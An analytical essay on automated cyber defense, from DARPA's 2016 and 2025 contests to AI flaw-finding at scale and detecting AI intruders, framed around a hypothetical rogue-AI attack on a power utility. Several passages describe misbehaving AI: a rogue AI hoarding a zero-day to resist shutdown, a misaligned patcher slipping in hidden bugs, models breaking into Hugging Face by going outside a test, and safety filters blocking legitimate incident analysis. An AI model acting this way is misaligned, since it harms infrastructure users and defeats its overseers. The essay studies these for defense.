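In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, Mayhem team leader Alex Rebert told Vamosi that ideally, Mayhem would have seen one round into the future and patched only what somebody was about to exploit. Instead, it relied on clues. If Mayhem found a bug within seconds, it patched the bug because its rivals would probably find it too. A crash in one of its own programs suggested that somebody was close to an attack. If a patch slowed a program by more than 5 percent, keeping the original was often better unless an attack seemed likely. Mayhem also sent rivals inputs that crashed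 their programs but that it couldn't turn into a real attack, to try to make them waste a round on patching. It patched only ten programs itself.

Mayhem's builders supplied the strategy behind these decisions. Computerworld describes the competing programs as applying preset policies. All seven systems had complete freedom to act within the game, but none had anything like general understanding.

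The table combines the final scores and the counts of exploited programs from Team Shellphish with Davidson's ranking on availability.

| System | Final score | Programs it exploited on rivals | Its own programs that rivals exploited | Rank on availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 | 4 |
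| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 | 7 |

Mechanical Phish exploited more programs than any other system and had fewer of its own exploited, yet it came third. Its builders, Team Shellphish, had expected attackers to break about 70 percent of the programs, so they had it patch every program once. Attacks were much rarer, and the system lost about 17,000 points during the rounds when patching took programs out of service. It also had to withdraw seventeen patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow. Team Shellphish later calculated that patching a program only after attacking it would have earned the system 271,506 points and first place.

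Xandra, built by GrammaTech and the University of Virginia, put 80 percent of its computing power into attack and 10 percent into defense, but it did best at defense. Davidson, a member of its team, reports that a rival got past its defenses only once, on one program for one round. Rivals exploited fourteen of its programs, presumably mostly before its protections were in place. By Davidson's figures, Xandra lost 13,441 points by defending programs that nobody ever exploited, compared with 25,308 for Mechanical Phish and 477 for Mayhem. Xandra's loss casts doubt on Team Shellphish's guess that it patched only when it detected an attack.

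Davidson subtracted these losses from the points that defense had saved and found a net gain for only Mayhem and Xandra, of 8,372 and 1,630 points. The other five systems each had a net loss of between about 10,000 and 25,000 points. Mechanical Phish's was 12,146, close to Team Shellphish's own estimate of 12,613.

### A system that did nothing

In *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), a security researcher used DARPA's round-by-round data to calculate that a hypothetical system that never attacked or patched would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish calculated a score of 255,678 for the same system, also enough for third, under the harsher assumption that it would keep losing points on a program once anyone had exploited it. Both figures may be slightly too high, since rivals might have held back attacks because everyone else had already patched.

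Mayhem came close to testing this when it stopped submitting attacks and patches around the middle of the contest. Its builders could see that it was still drawing power, but they were not allowed to fix it. From round 71 to round 94, its score in fuzyll's data was exactly that of the idle system. It won because it had built a large early lead, earning more than 3,000 points in rounds where doing nothing would have earned about 2,400. A person might have repaired the fault in minutes, but the best system was out of action for hours, which is a serious drawback of working without people.

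Patching hurt scores largely because the attackers were weak, since no system exploited more than 15 of the 82 programs. Against attackers that could break 70 percent of the programs, patching everything might well have been the right strategy.

The placings below first are also somewhat doubtful. Team Shellphish found that availability scores differed between teams by up to 1.6 percentage points in a program's first round, before anybody could have patched it. Swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams would have shifted their relative scores by 3.2 percent, more than the gap between second and third place. Team Shellphish was the unluckiest, so it had a motive to point this out, but it also concluded that the measurement error couldn't have cost Mayhem its victory.

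The systems' speed is less open to dispute. Davidson reports that they identified and patched critical flaws, including Heartbleed, in under five minutes, though he concedes in the same slides that they missed many flaws. Electronic Specifier's *GrammaTech places second in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* reports that Xandra exposed a bug that DARPA did not know about.

### Mayhem against human teams

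The next day Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, against fourteen teams of some of the best human hackers in the world. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, had correctly predicted that it would come last. Mayhem scored 72,047 points, according to the organizers' results (LegitBS, *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, 2016). The team just above it scored 73,368, and the winner, PPP, a team with roots at Carnegie Mellon, scored 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at many times during the contest.

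Several members of the Mayhem and PPP teams explained the result to Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*. The organizers had rebuilt the contest's infrastructure separately because DARPA feared leaks, and they had little chance to test it with Mayhem. The network traffic records they supplied had the sender and receiver reversed. A human team noticed this and swapped them back, but Mayhem could not interpret the traffic until Rebert spent much of a night fixing the problem. Mayhem then found a few more crashes. The programs were also harder and fewer, perhaps a dozen instead of 82, which gave less advantage to a machine whose main strength was getting through a lot of work quickly.

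Other conditions favoured Mayhem. That year DEF CON had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge's format and operating system so that a machine could take part, and the rules let people help it. But the human teams had brought their own analysis tools. Ned, who worked with both Mayhem and PPP, said it never became clear how Mayhem would have done on equal terms. The final score is therefore poor evidence of how large the gap between people and machines was in 2016.

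PPP's members had found a bug that let them write a single zero byte in the wrong place, and thought it would be very tedious to turn into an attack. While one of them was still working on it, Mayhem attacked PPP through the same bug with a multi-stage exploit. PPP and other teams also copied some of Mayhem's patches, which PPP knew would not contain the backdoors that a human team might add.

So a narrow system could beat general opponents at a job its builders had defined for it, and even supply them with defenses. But it failed to detect that two labels were swapped, a much easier task, because nobody had programmed it to check. Brumley similarly says that machines look only for the kinds of flaw people have programmed them to find, while people invent new kinds. This supports the claim that handling an unforeseen move requires general understanding, but that understanding didn't have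 to be inside the defender, since one person got Mayhem working again with a night of work. A night might have been too long against an attacker working at machine speed.

### What the design left out

Real software is larger and messier than anything in the contest, with files, networks and decades of old code, but the methods did transfer to some extent. Brumley describes running Mayhem on 37,391 real Linux programs for about five minutes each, which uncovered 13,875 new bugs at a cost of 28 cents per bug. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes adapting another system from the contest to audit commercial code. Finding bugs is only part of the work, though, and a patch that broke a real program would harm its users. DARPA later took up finding and patching flaws again in the AI Cyber Challenge, the subject of *SoK* (2026).

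The systems in the contest tried to fool one another, but there were no employees or customers to deceive. Mechanical Phish planted fake flaws in its patched programs to waste its rivals' time, and a real backdoor in case a rival copied them. In the attack on the power utility, however, the agent gets past the software by persuading a member of staff, which none of the seven systems could have prevented. The systems also didn't have to search a network for an intruder who was already inside, a job for which researchers have since trained other defenders.

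Nobody could attack the contest itself, either. The systems could not even launch their own attacks and had to submit them to the organizers, who decided when to run them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 raised their test score by going outside the test. The 2016 systems were built with no way to consider such a move.

Finally, the attackers in the contest competed only for points. Each program was in play for a limited number of rounds, so an unused attack soon became worthless, and Mechanical Phish attacked as early and as often as it could. A rogue AI that found a zero-day in the utility's login software would have more reason to wait. It could keep the flaw secret for months and use it when people tried to shut the AI down.

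## Automated discovery and repair of software flaws

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 in partnership with ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research. Contestants worked on real open-source software rather than the small programs written for the Cyber Grand Challenge. They also had large language models, which can read and write code and did not exist in 2016. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the winner in August 2025.

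The fullest account of the final is *SoK*, a 2026 systematic study based on the systems' code, the contest database and conversations with the teams. Taesoo Kim, a co-author, led the winning team, which may bias the study's explanation of the ranking.

The seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, 48 of which counted toward the score. The organizers built the challenges from 24 real C and Java programs, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code, and planted 63 flaws in them. Most flaws were new variations on old bugs, so a language model could not simply reproduce the answer from its training data. Some challenges covered an entire program and others only a recent change to one.

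Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Each team's system ran in an isolated network that connected only to the contest's servers, the language models and the software needed to build the programs. The systems were therefore bounded, although they used broad models. They resembled the patching pipeline described earlier, except that no maintainer had to approve repairs.

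### From suspect code to a submitted patch

One of the planted flaws, in a Java library called commons-compress, shows how such a system works. The library unpacks archives such as ZIP files. An archive stores a name for each file inside it, and a malicious name containing "../" can make the library write the file outside the intended folder, perhaps over an important system file. The contest's version of the library cleaned up such names before decoding them, so an attacker could hide the dangerous characters in the encoding that web addresses use.

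A cyber reasoning system deals with a flaw like this in six steps:

1. **Pick suspect code.** Most of the finalists first listed places where a flaw seemed likely. They combined a language model's judgment with conventional analysis tools and lists of functions that programmers often misuse. Here the suspect code is the part that turns a name in the archive into a location on the disk.
2. **Produce a proof of vulnerability.** The system needs an input that triggers the flaw, in this case an archive with an encoded name. Fuzzers try huge numbers of inputs, and a language model can write a short script that constructs one deliberately. Several systems gave the model's failed attempts to the fuzzer as starting points.
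3. **Find the root cause.** The failure appears when the library writes a file to the wrong place, but the mistake is earlier, in the order of cleaning and decoding.
4. **Write a patch.** The correct repair is to decode the name first and clean it up afterwards.
5. **Test the patch.** The system rebuilds the program, runs the proof of vulnerability again and usually runs the project's own tests. If something fails, it goes back and tries again with the error message in hand.
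6. **Submit the patch.** The system first removes duplicates, since one patch may answer several proofs of vulnerability.

Some steps need broader abilities than others. A fuzzer can often do the second step alone, but finding a root cause and writing a repair take a wider understanding of code. The retries involve only a little agency, because the goal and the tests stay fixed. None of the steps requires freedom to act outside a test machine, since the result is a text file that somebody can read before using it.

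A patch was worth up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two, and both lost value the longer a system took. Systems could earn smaller amounts by judging bug reports, and more by correctly linking a flaw to its patch. The organizers multiplied the score on each challenge by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the share of submissions that were correct. If half were wrong, the factor was 1 − (1/2)^4, or about 0.94, so the system lost only about 6 percent of its points. DARPA wanted to encourage experiments, but volunteer software maintainers would be much less forgiving if half the reports they received were wrong.

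### Counting the results

The published results differ mainly because the organizers changed their count of planted flaws. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gave the total as 70, of which the systems had together found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86 and 68 percent. The same announcement describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, but it is the share of all 63, since 43 of 54 would be 80 percent.

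*SoK* also counts 63 flaws, after leaving out five challenges that lacked a harness (a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test). Those challenges may account for the seven missing flaws, though DARPA gave no reason in its correction.

In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. Better language models probably explain much of the improvement, but the organizers had also changed the projects and relaxed the limits on computing. The totals also combine the work of all seven systems, so a defender who ran only one would have found and fixed fewer flaws.

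The systems also found real flaws, which nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11. *SoK*, based on a later analysis of the full contest database, counts 25 across ten projects, with patches for 12. Most of the real flaws in Java programs made the program run out of memory or stack space, which can crash it but doesn't usually let an attacker take control.

The average patch took 45 minutes, down from two hours in the semifinal. DARPA's announcement gives the often-quoted figure of about $152 as the average cost per competition task, but Carney's slides define it as the cost per success, where a success could be a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a correct judgment of a bug report or a correct link between them. The teams spent about $359,000 in all. Dividing that by $152 gives roughly 2,360 successes, so the count must include the same flaws many times over. Dividing the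 total by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. That is a high estimate for a single system, because seven systems were duplicating one another's work, but it is closer to what most people would mean by the cost of fixing a flaw.

### Reliability decided the ranking

The table gives each team's final score and the points it earned for patches, with the main problem that *SoK* identifies.

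| Team | Final score | Points for patches | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 171.0 | Failed on all challenges from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 100.9 | Stopped working after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 101.6 | Stopped after the fourth phase; many wrong submissions |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 68.8 | Many wrong submissions |
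| Shellphish | 135.9 | 54.3 | Configuration error; 53 components to coordinate |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 14.2 | Bug in the code that submitted patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 4.9 | Crashed after exhausting its resources |

Team Atlanta was ahead early, but it gained most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working. Theori would have come second without its 16.3-point penalty for inaccurate submissions. Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 proofs of vulnerability for a single flaw before it crashed. *SoK* concludes that a system that reliably applied ordinary techniques would have finished in the top three.

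The failures were often mundane. Building Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, produced so many large files that some systems ran out of disk space or memory. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input only once discarded a correct answer. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, Kim recalls finding a serious fault in the winning Team Atlanta's system six hours before the deadline, and worrying that a single line of code could ruin two years of work.

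An engineer could have quickly fixed many of these faults, including the one that stalled Mayhem in 2016, if the rules had allowed it. The ban on human help was useful for measuring autonomy, but a software company has little reason to copy it, because the company's patching system can stop for an hour while someone restarts it. The contest shows that a patching system can work for days without people, but it is therefore weak evidence for giving such a system more freedom.

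### What language models added to fuzzing

*SoK* reports an experiment that used simpler tools under ideal conditions to separate the difficulty of the flaws from the reliability of the systems. The researchers ran an ordinary fuzzer on each relevant harness for up to six hours, using 16 processor cores, and repeated this three times. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Memory errors in C tend to cause crashes that a fuzzer can detect, while many of the Java flaws required a carefully structured input.

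The full systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. For 15 of them, the challenge pointed to a recent code change, which gave the system a rough location to search. Other flaws could be triggered only by inputs that random changes almost never produce, such as a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form. A language model can work out the required format by reading the program.

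*SoK* credits language models with finding most of the 22 flaws. The best evidence is the Fuzzing Brain team's system, which combined plain fuzzing with language models and little else, yet found several of the flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The team had also used AI to write over 90 percent of the system's code.

Neither the fuzzer nor the full systems found the remaining seven flaws. Two were in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and reaching them required calculations such as encryption that language models of the time repeatedly got wrong. In a Java program for reading PDFs, easy flaws hid harder ones because the program froze on the first flaw every time, and no system temporarily repaired that flaw to look further.

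A narrow tool could find about half of the flaws, and adding broad models brought the total to nearly nine tenths. This is good evidence that breadth helps find flaws. The fuzzer did have an advantage, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw.

### A general coding agent and a specialized patching agent

The same experiment compared how well two agents wrote patches. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. MultiRetrieval, which Team Atlanta had used in its own system, is a simple agent with instructions and search tools specialized for security patches. Both received a working proof of vulnerability and the crash report for each flaw, and had three runs. Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws, and MultiRetrieval 31.

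Both agents used the same broad model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the general agent's slight lead can't show that general models outperform narrow ones. The agents differed in their instructions, tools and number of attempts. The specialized agent was also deliberately minimal, with no separate step for finding the root cause.

The difference is also small enough that it could easily be chance. Of the 36 flaws that at least one agent patched, both patched 28, only Claude Code patched 5, and only MultiRetrieval patched 3. Neither agent's result can be compared with the fuzzer's 34, because the fuzzer was finding flaws and the agents were repairing flaws that somebody had already found.

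Neither agent had to choose which code to examine, divide its time between dozens of projects or keep running for six days. The full systems had to do all three, and they correctly patched 16 flaws that both agents had failed to patch. But there were nine flaws that at least one agent patched and none of the full systems did. *SoK* attributes these failures mostly to time limits, crashes and missing proofs of vulnerability, since the full systems contained comparable patching agents.

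A comparison of narrow and general defenders would need an attacker and a patching program that can do nothing else. In 2016, rivals could study and attack one another's patches. In 2025, the organizers tested each patch against all the teams' proofs of vulnerability, which is a demanding test, but nobody tried to break the patch after seeing it.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

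Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected those for 20 of them, or 38 percent. For MultiRetrieval it was 26 of 57, or 46 percent. *SoK* describes several kinds of mistake:

- **Hiding the symptom.** When a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the cause in place.
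- **Fixing only part of the flaw.** In Mongoose, a small web server for embedded devices, the agents repaired the files named in the crash report. The compiler was using a combined copy of the code, which still had the flaw.
- **Changing what the program does.** One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along edges.
- **Adding a new bug.** A patch to systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux computers, stopped one flaw but made the program leak memory.

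These mistakes show that a repair is harder to check than a discovery. A computer can check a proof of vulnerability by running it and seeing whether the program fails. A correct patch must remove the flaw and preserve everything the program is supposed to do, and no test suite covers all of that. In one Wireshark challenge, judging a patch required knowing how a protocol for industrial cameras assigns memory addresses. Broad knowledge is therefore more valuable for repairing flaws and reviewing the repairs than for confirming that a flaw exists.

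The full systems mostly did better. In the final, 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 79 percent of Trail of Bits' were accurate. Shellphish reached 100 percent, helped by strict filtering that included five minutes of fuzzing on each patched program. Theori and Fuzzing Brain reached only 32 and 23 percent, largely because of bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs of vulnerability, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticize the patch. These checks improve accuracy without giving the system more freedom.

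Human review was by far the most laborious part of the experiment. Reviewing the patches took two person-weeks, while the language models for both agents cost about $341 in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and current models very likely make fewer of these mistakes. But since mistakes can pass the automatic tests, a misaligned AI used to repair software could deliberately write patches that fix one flaw and quietly introduce another, in programs that run on millions of computers. This is a strong reason to have people, or an independent AI that they trust, approve patches before release, even when the patching system seems very good.

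### From the contest to real software

After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software, up to $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million.

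The teams had to change their systems for this work. The contest had required data for a scoring program, but maintainers need a report they can read. Real projects also don't come with a harness for each part. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices, because the software in them usually comes as machine code, without the source code that language models read best.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to accept the help. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how the tools would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission. Many operators run customized devices on which patches are hard to test or impossible to install. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, says these organizations are particularly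 interested in the systems' ability to test repairs.

Some of the contest's people and methods moved to large companies. Microsoft (2026) says that several members of Team Atlanta joined the group behind its system MDASH, which coordinates many AI agents to find and confirm flaws. According to InfoQ (2026), MDASH scored 88.45 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws, about five points above the next entry. Microsoft concludes that the framework around the models matters more than any single model.

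That lesson is only partly convincing. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. A rise of more than 65 points in under two years is hard to explain without better models, and a five-point lead is small by comparison. Both companies also have products to promote, Microsoft a framework and Anthropic a model. A defender would want both a good model and a good framework, but the framework is easier to keep bounded because people can inspect its code and permissions.

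### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were finding flaws on a far larger scale than the contest had. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes one run of an automatic pipeline that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Like the pipelines in the contest, it uses separate agents and moves from finding flaws to validating them, assessing whether an attacker could exploit them, and patching them.

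Anthropic made its model Claude Mythos Preview available to selected organizations in a program called Project Glasswing. After one month they had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. A separate effort by Anthropic (2026) to scan open-source software had reached the following totals by 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the models had found | 37,966 |
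| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |

Only about one in eight of the reported flaws had a patch, and Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. By either count, most of the reported flaws were still open. The ledger and the table both come from Anthropic, so the counts may differ only because the company is slower to update the ledger than the table.

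Trail of Bits' *Issues found* gives somewhat better figures for a joint effort with OpenAI that also supplies patches. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of the 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 projects, and had yet to decide on fixes for another 213. The other 1,357 had not reached either stage. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, researchers using one of the company's models found a critical flaw in the web language PHP. Here too, maintainers had to complete the repair.

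Maintainers disagree about the quality of the reports. Anthropic's reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the findings they examined, counting duplicates and real bugs that maintainers may not consider worth fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, said in November that he had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Poireault. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he received 372 reports in one night, tested them all and found no false positives. Curl has had years of intensive testing, which may leave fewer real flaws to report. The two maintainers may also use different standards, since one project may treat a crash as a security flaw and another may treat it as an ordinary bug.

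Even perfect bug reports create work for the developers who fix the flaws. Radare2 has more than a million lines of code and a policy of fixing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, but its one main maintainer works on it as a hobby. Firefox shipped 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. Those fixes took more than 100 developers about two months, by the same account.

One remedy is to filter the findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings from MDASH to 99 checked reports for six projects. Automated filtering was still unreliable in the 2025 contest. The organizers sent the systems 13 bug reports, five of them false, and the two best-documented systems that relied on a language model's judgment classified only ten and nine correctly.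 Systems that relied on a proof of vulnerability could confirm a true report by triggering the flaw, but failing to trigger it did not prove that the report was false.

Another remedy would be to let the AI install patches without asking anyone, which would remove the queue for human review along with the protection that review provides. The products on sale mostly do not allow this. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that builds and runs real attacks to check whether a flaw matters, but does so inside sandboxes that the customer manages. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google added further controls on such agents in November 2026. OpenAI released a security agent called Aardvark in October 2025 and, according to its *Introducing Aardvark*, renamed it Codex Security the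 following March. The agent is now part of a wider set of defensive tools that OpenAI promises, in *Daybreak*, to keep under human control.

Such bounds matter more as the agents improve. A system that repairs flaws by first writing working attacks has the same skills that OpenAI's models used to break into Hugging Face, and its sandbox has to withstand attacks that use them. The system can at least work under tight restrictions, because it needs a copy of the code and a place to run it, but no access to the live network that the code will eventually protect.

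### Which step of the attack patching can block

Patching blocks the first step of the attack on the power utility, which relies on a zero-day in the remote login software. How much this helps depends on how many flaws remain. If the software has five flaws that would let the agent in, and each has an independent 68 percent chance of repair, the rate for planted flaws in the 2025 final, the chance that all five are repaired is 0.68^5, or about 15 percent. At a rate of 95 percent per flaw, it would be about 77 percent. Patching alone can therefore keep out a capable attacker only if the tools are very thorough, though every repair increases the time and resources an attacker needs to find a remaining flaw.

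Software can still contain flaws after developers fix everything one tool finds. Radare2's maintainer fixed everything that an early version of OpenAI's security tools found, and months later Anthropic's scanner reported 372 more flaws. A rogue AI that is more capable than the defenders' model could likewise find flaws that their tools missed. This is the main way the attacker's capability affects patching, so the defenders need a model that is nearly as good at reading code. That model can still work in a closed environment and have no goal beyond the next repair.

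Patching can also hinder the second step, the move through the office network. All 948 Linux flaws in OpenAI's run were of a kind that lets someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it, which an intruder often needs after getting in. The control equipment in the fourth step is harder to protect this way because it may be old, customized and difficult to update. Patching does nothing about the deception in the third step or the spare copies. If the agent entered before the repair, the patch closes the opening but leaves the agent inside the network.

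## Detecting an intruding AI and responding inside a network

An intruder that is already inside a network can still fail if the defenders notice it and cut it off in time. Security teams and their software do this in a continuous loop. At the power utility, once the agent has reached the office computers, the loop would run as follows:

1. **Collect signals.** Each computer records logins, newly started programs and network connections, and sends the records to a central store.
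2. **Score them.** Software compares the records with known attacks and with the network's usual activity, and marks the suspicious ones.
3. **Decide.** A person or a fixed rule chooses whether to respond, and how.
4. **Act.** Software cuts a machine off from the network, locks an account or restores a computer from a clean copy.

Computers do the collecting and scoring at machine speed, and for familiar attacks they often take the last two steps as well. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes "playbooks" that isolate or rebuild a machine as soon as a known attack pattern appears, without human approval. A playbook is a narrow system with complete freedom to act, like the malware classifier that quarantines files immediately. Companies still rely on people when the signals are ambiguous, which slows the loop.

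People seem to have been slower than the automated monitoring in responding to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July, a Saturday to a Monday. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert took longer to reach someone that weekend.

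The investigation needed broad competence. Language-model agents analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Both the filters and the local setup limited a broad model, but the filters stopped the work and the local setup made it safer. Defenders therefore need to choose their limits before an emergency and test them on realistic data.

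### Signatures, anomalies and decoys

Signature detection compares activity with a list of known attacks, such as the fingerprints of malicious files. It is fast and uses few resources, but it only catches attacks that somebody has seen before. In a report on detecting AI attackers, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect this to become a serious weakness. A conventional worm behaves the same way on every machine, so one signature can stop all its copies. An AI agent can write new code for each target, so any signature it leaves is likely to be useful for a shorter time.

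Elastic, which sells security software, is more optimistic. It matched each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion to detection rules it already offered, because the new attacker used familiar techniques such as stealing credentials and moving between groups of machines. But Elastic did this after the intrusion, and a rule that covers a kind of behaviour won't necessarily catch every case in time.

Anomaly detection builds a statistical model of normal activity and flags departures from it, so it can catch new kinds of attack without information about the attacker's goals. But most unusual activity is harmless, since people change jobs, install software and work odd hours. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also expect hostile agents to become harder to pick out as companies give routine administration to their own AI agents. They propose that legitimate agents dealing with critical infrastructure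 carry identifiers that a computer can verify, which would leave fewer unexplained agents to investigate.

A decoy, often called a honeypot, is a machine, file or account that has no legitimate use. Almost any contact with it is suspicious, so it gives few false alarms. In *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab* (Schoenhentz, 2026), an AI agent attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice network that contained a decoy linked to a firewall. The firewall automatically blocked the agent's address on its first scan. The demonstration comes from Trapster, which sells the decoy, and a single run in a practice network is weak evidence. It does show that a defender can stop a much more capable attacker with a rule as simple as blocking any address that contacts a decoy. The rule works only if the attacker touches the decoy, and a capable agent may learn to recognize common ones.

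Researchers have also used decoys to count AI attackers on the open internet. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up vulnerable servers containing hidden instructions addressed to language models. An ordinary attack program ignores such text, but an AI agent may obey it. A person might too, so the researchers also measured how quickly each visitor replied. *Hunting for AI Hackers* classifies a visitor as a "potential" AI agent if it follows the instructions and as "confirmed" if it also passes the timing test.

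After about three months, Reworr and Volkov had logged 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents. The project's website, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, lists 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones up to December 2025, or one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions or so. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

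These figures are probably too low, because the decoys miss every agent that ignores planted instructions, and developers increasingly train models to ignore them. The figures also predate the large improvement in AI hacking ability during 2026. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by April of that year, the UK's AI Security Institute had found two models that could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended network without human help. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how common AI attackers are now. But any detector that looks for a particular kind of intruder has to cope with intruders this rare.

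### Why a good detector mostly raises false alarms

Suppose a large network has 10 million sessions a day, where a session is one period of activity by a user or program, and 10 of them are hostile. The detector catches 99 percent of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Although the detector sounds excellent, only about one in a thousand of its alarms is real. Catching every hostile session would add only one true alarm every ten days on average. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless session in a million, instead of one in a thousand.

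If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, 10,000 alarms take nearly 1,700 hours, a full day's work for more than 200 people. Software could isolate the machines automatically instead, but false alarms would then cause outages. If the network has 50,000 machines and each false alarm disconnects a different one for an hour, a fifth of the machines would go offline at some point every day in an effort to stop about ten intruders. In a hospital or a utility, these outages could easily do more damage than the intruders.

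Isolation is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the expected cost of a needless outage. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm prevented and C the cost of the outage, the condition is:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With the detector above, H has to be about 1,010 times C. That may be true of a server that controls a power station's turbines, but not of an ordinary office laptop.

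The most effective remedy is to require several independent signals to agree. In the table, each additional signal is assumed to catch 90 percent of hostile sessions and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

| Signals that must agree | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | How many times C the harm H must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |
| Two | 8.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Three | 8.0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

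With this improvement, the defenders miss about two intruders a day instead of almost none. The signals must also be independent. An administrator who installs a new backup program, for example, may trigger two detectors at once. If a tenth of the original false alarms also triggered the second detector in this way, about 1,000 false alarms would remain instead of 10. Different kinds of signals are less likely to produce false alarms together. At the utility, an unusual login, contact with a decoy and a switching command that matches no repair order would together be much stronger evidence than three measurements of network traffic.

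An intruder also produces more evidence the longer it works. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions by the agents that attacked Hugging Face failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Even a small chance of noticing each action adds up over thousands of actions, as with Carlsmith's spot checks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success, because every failed attempt gives defenders another chance to detect the intrusion.

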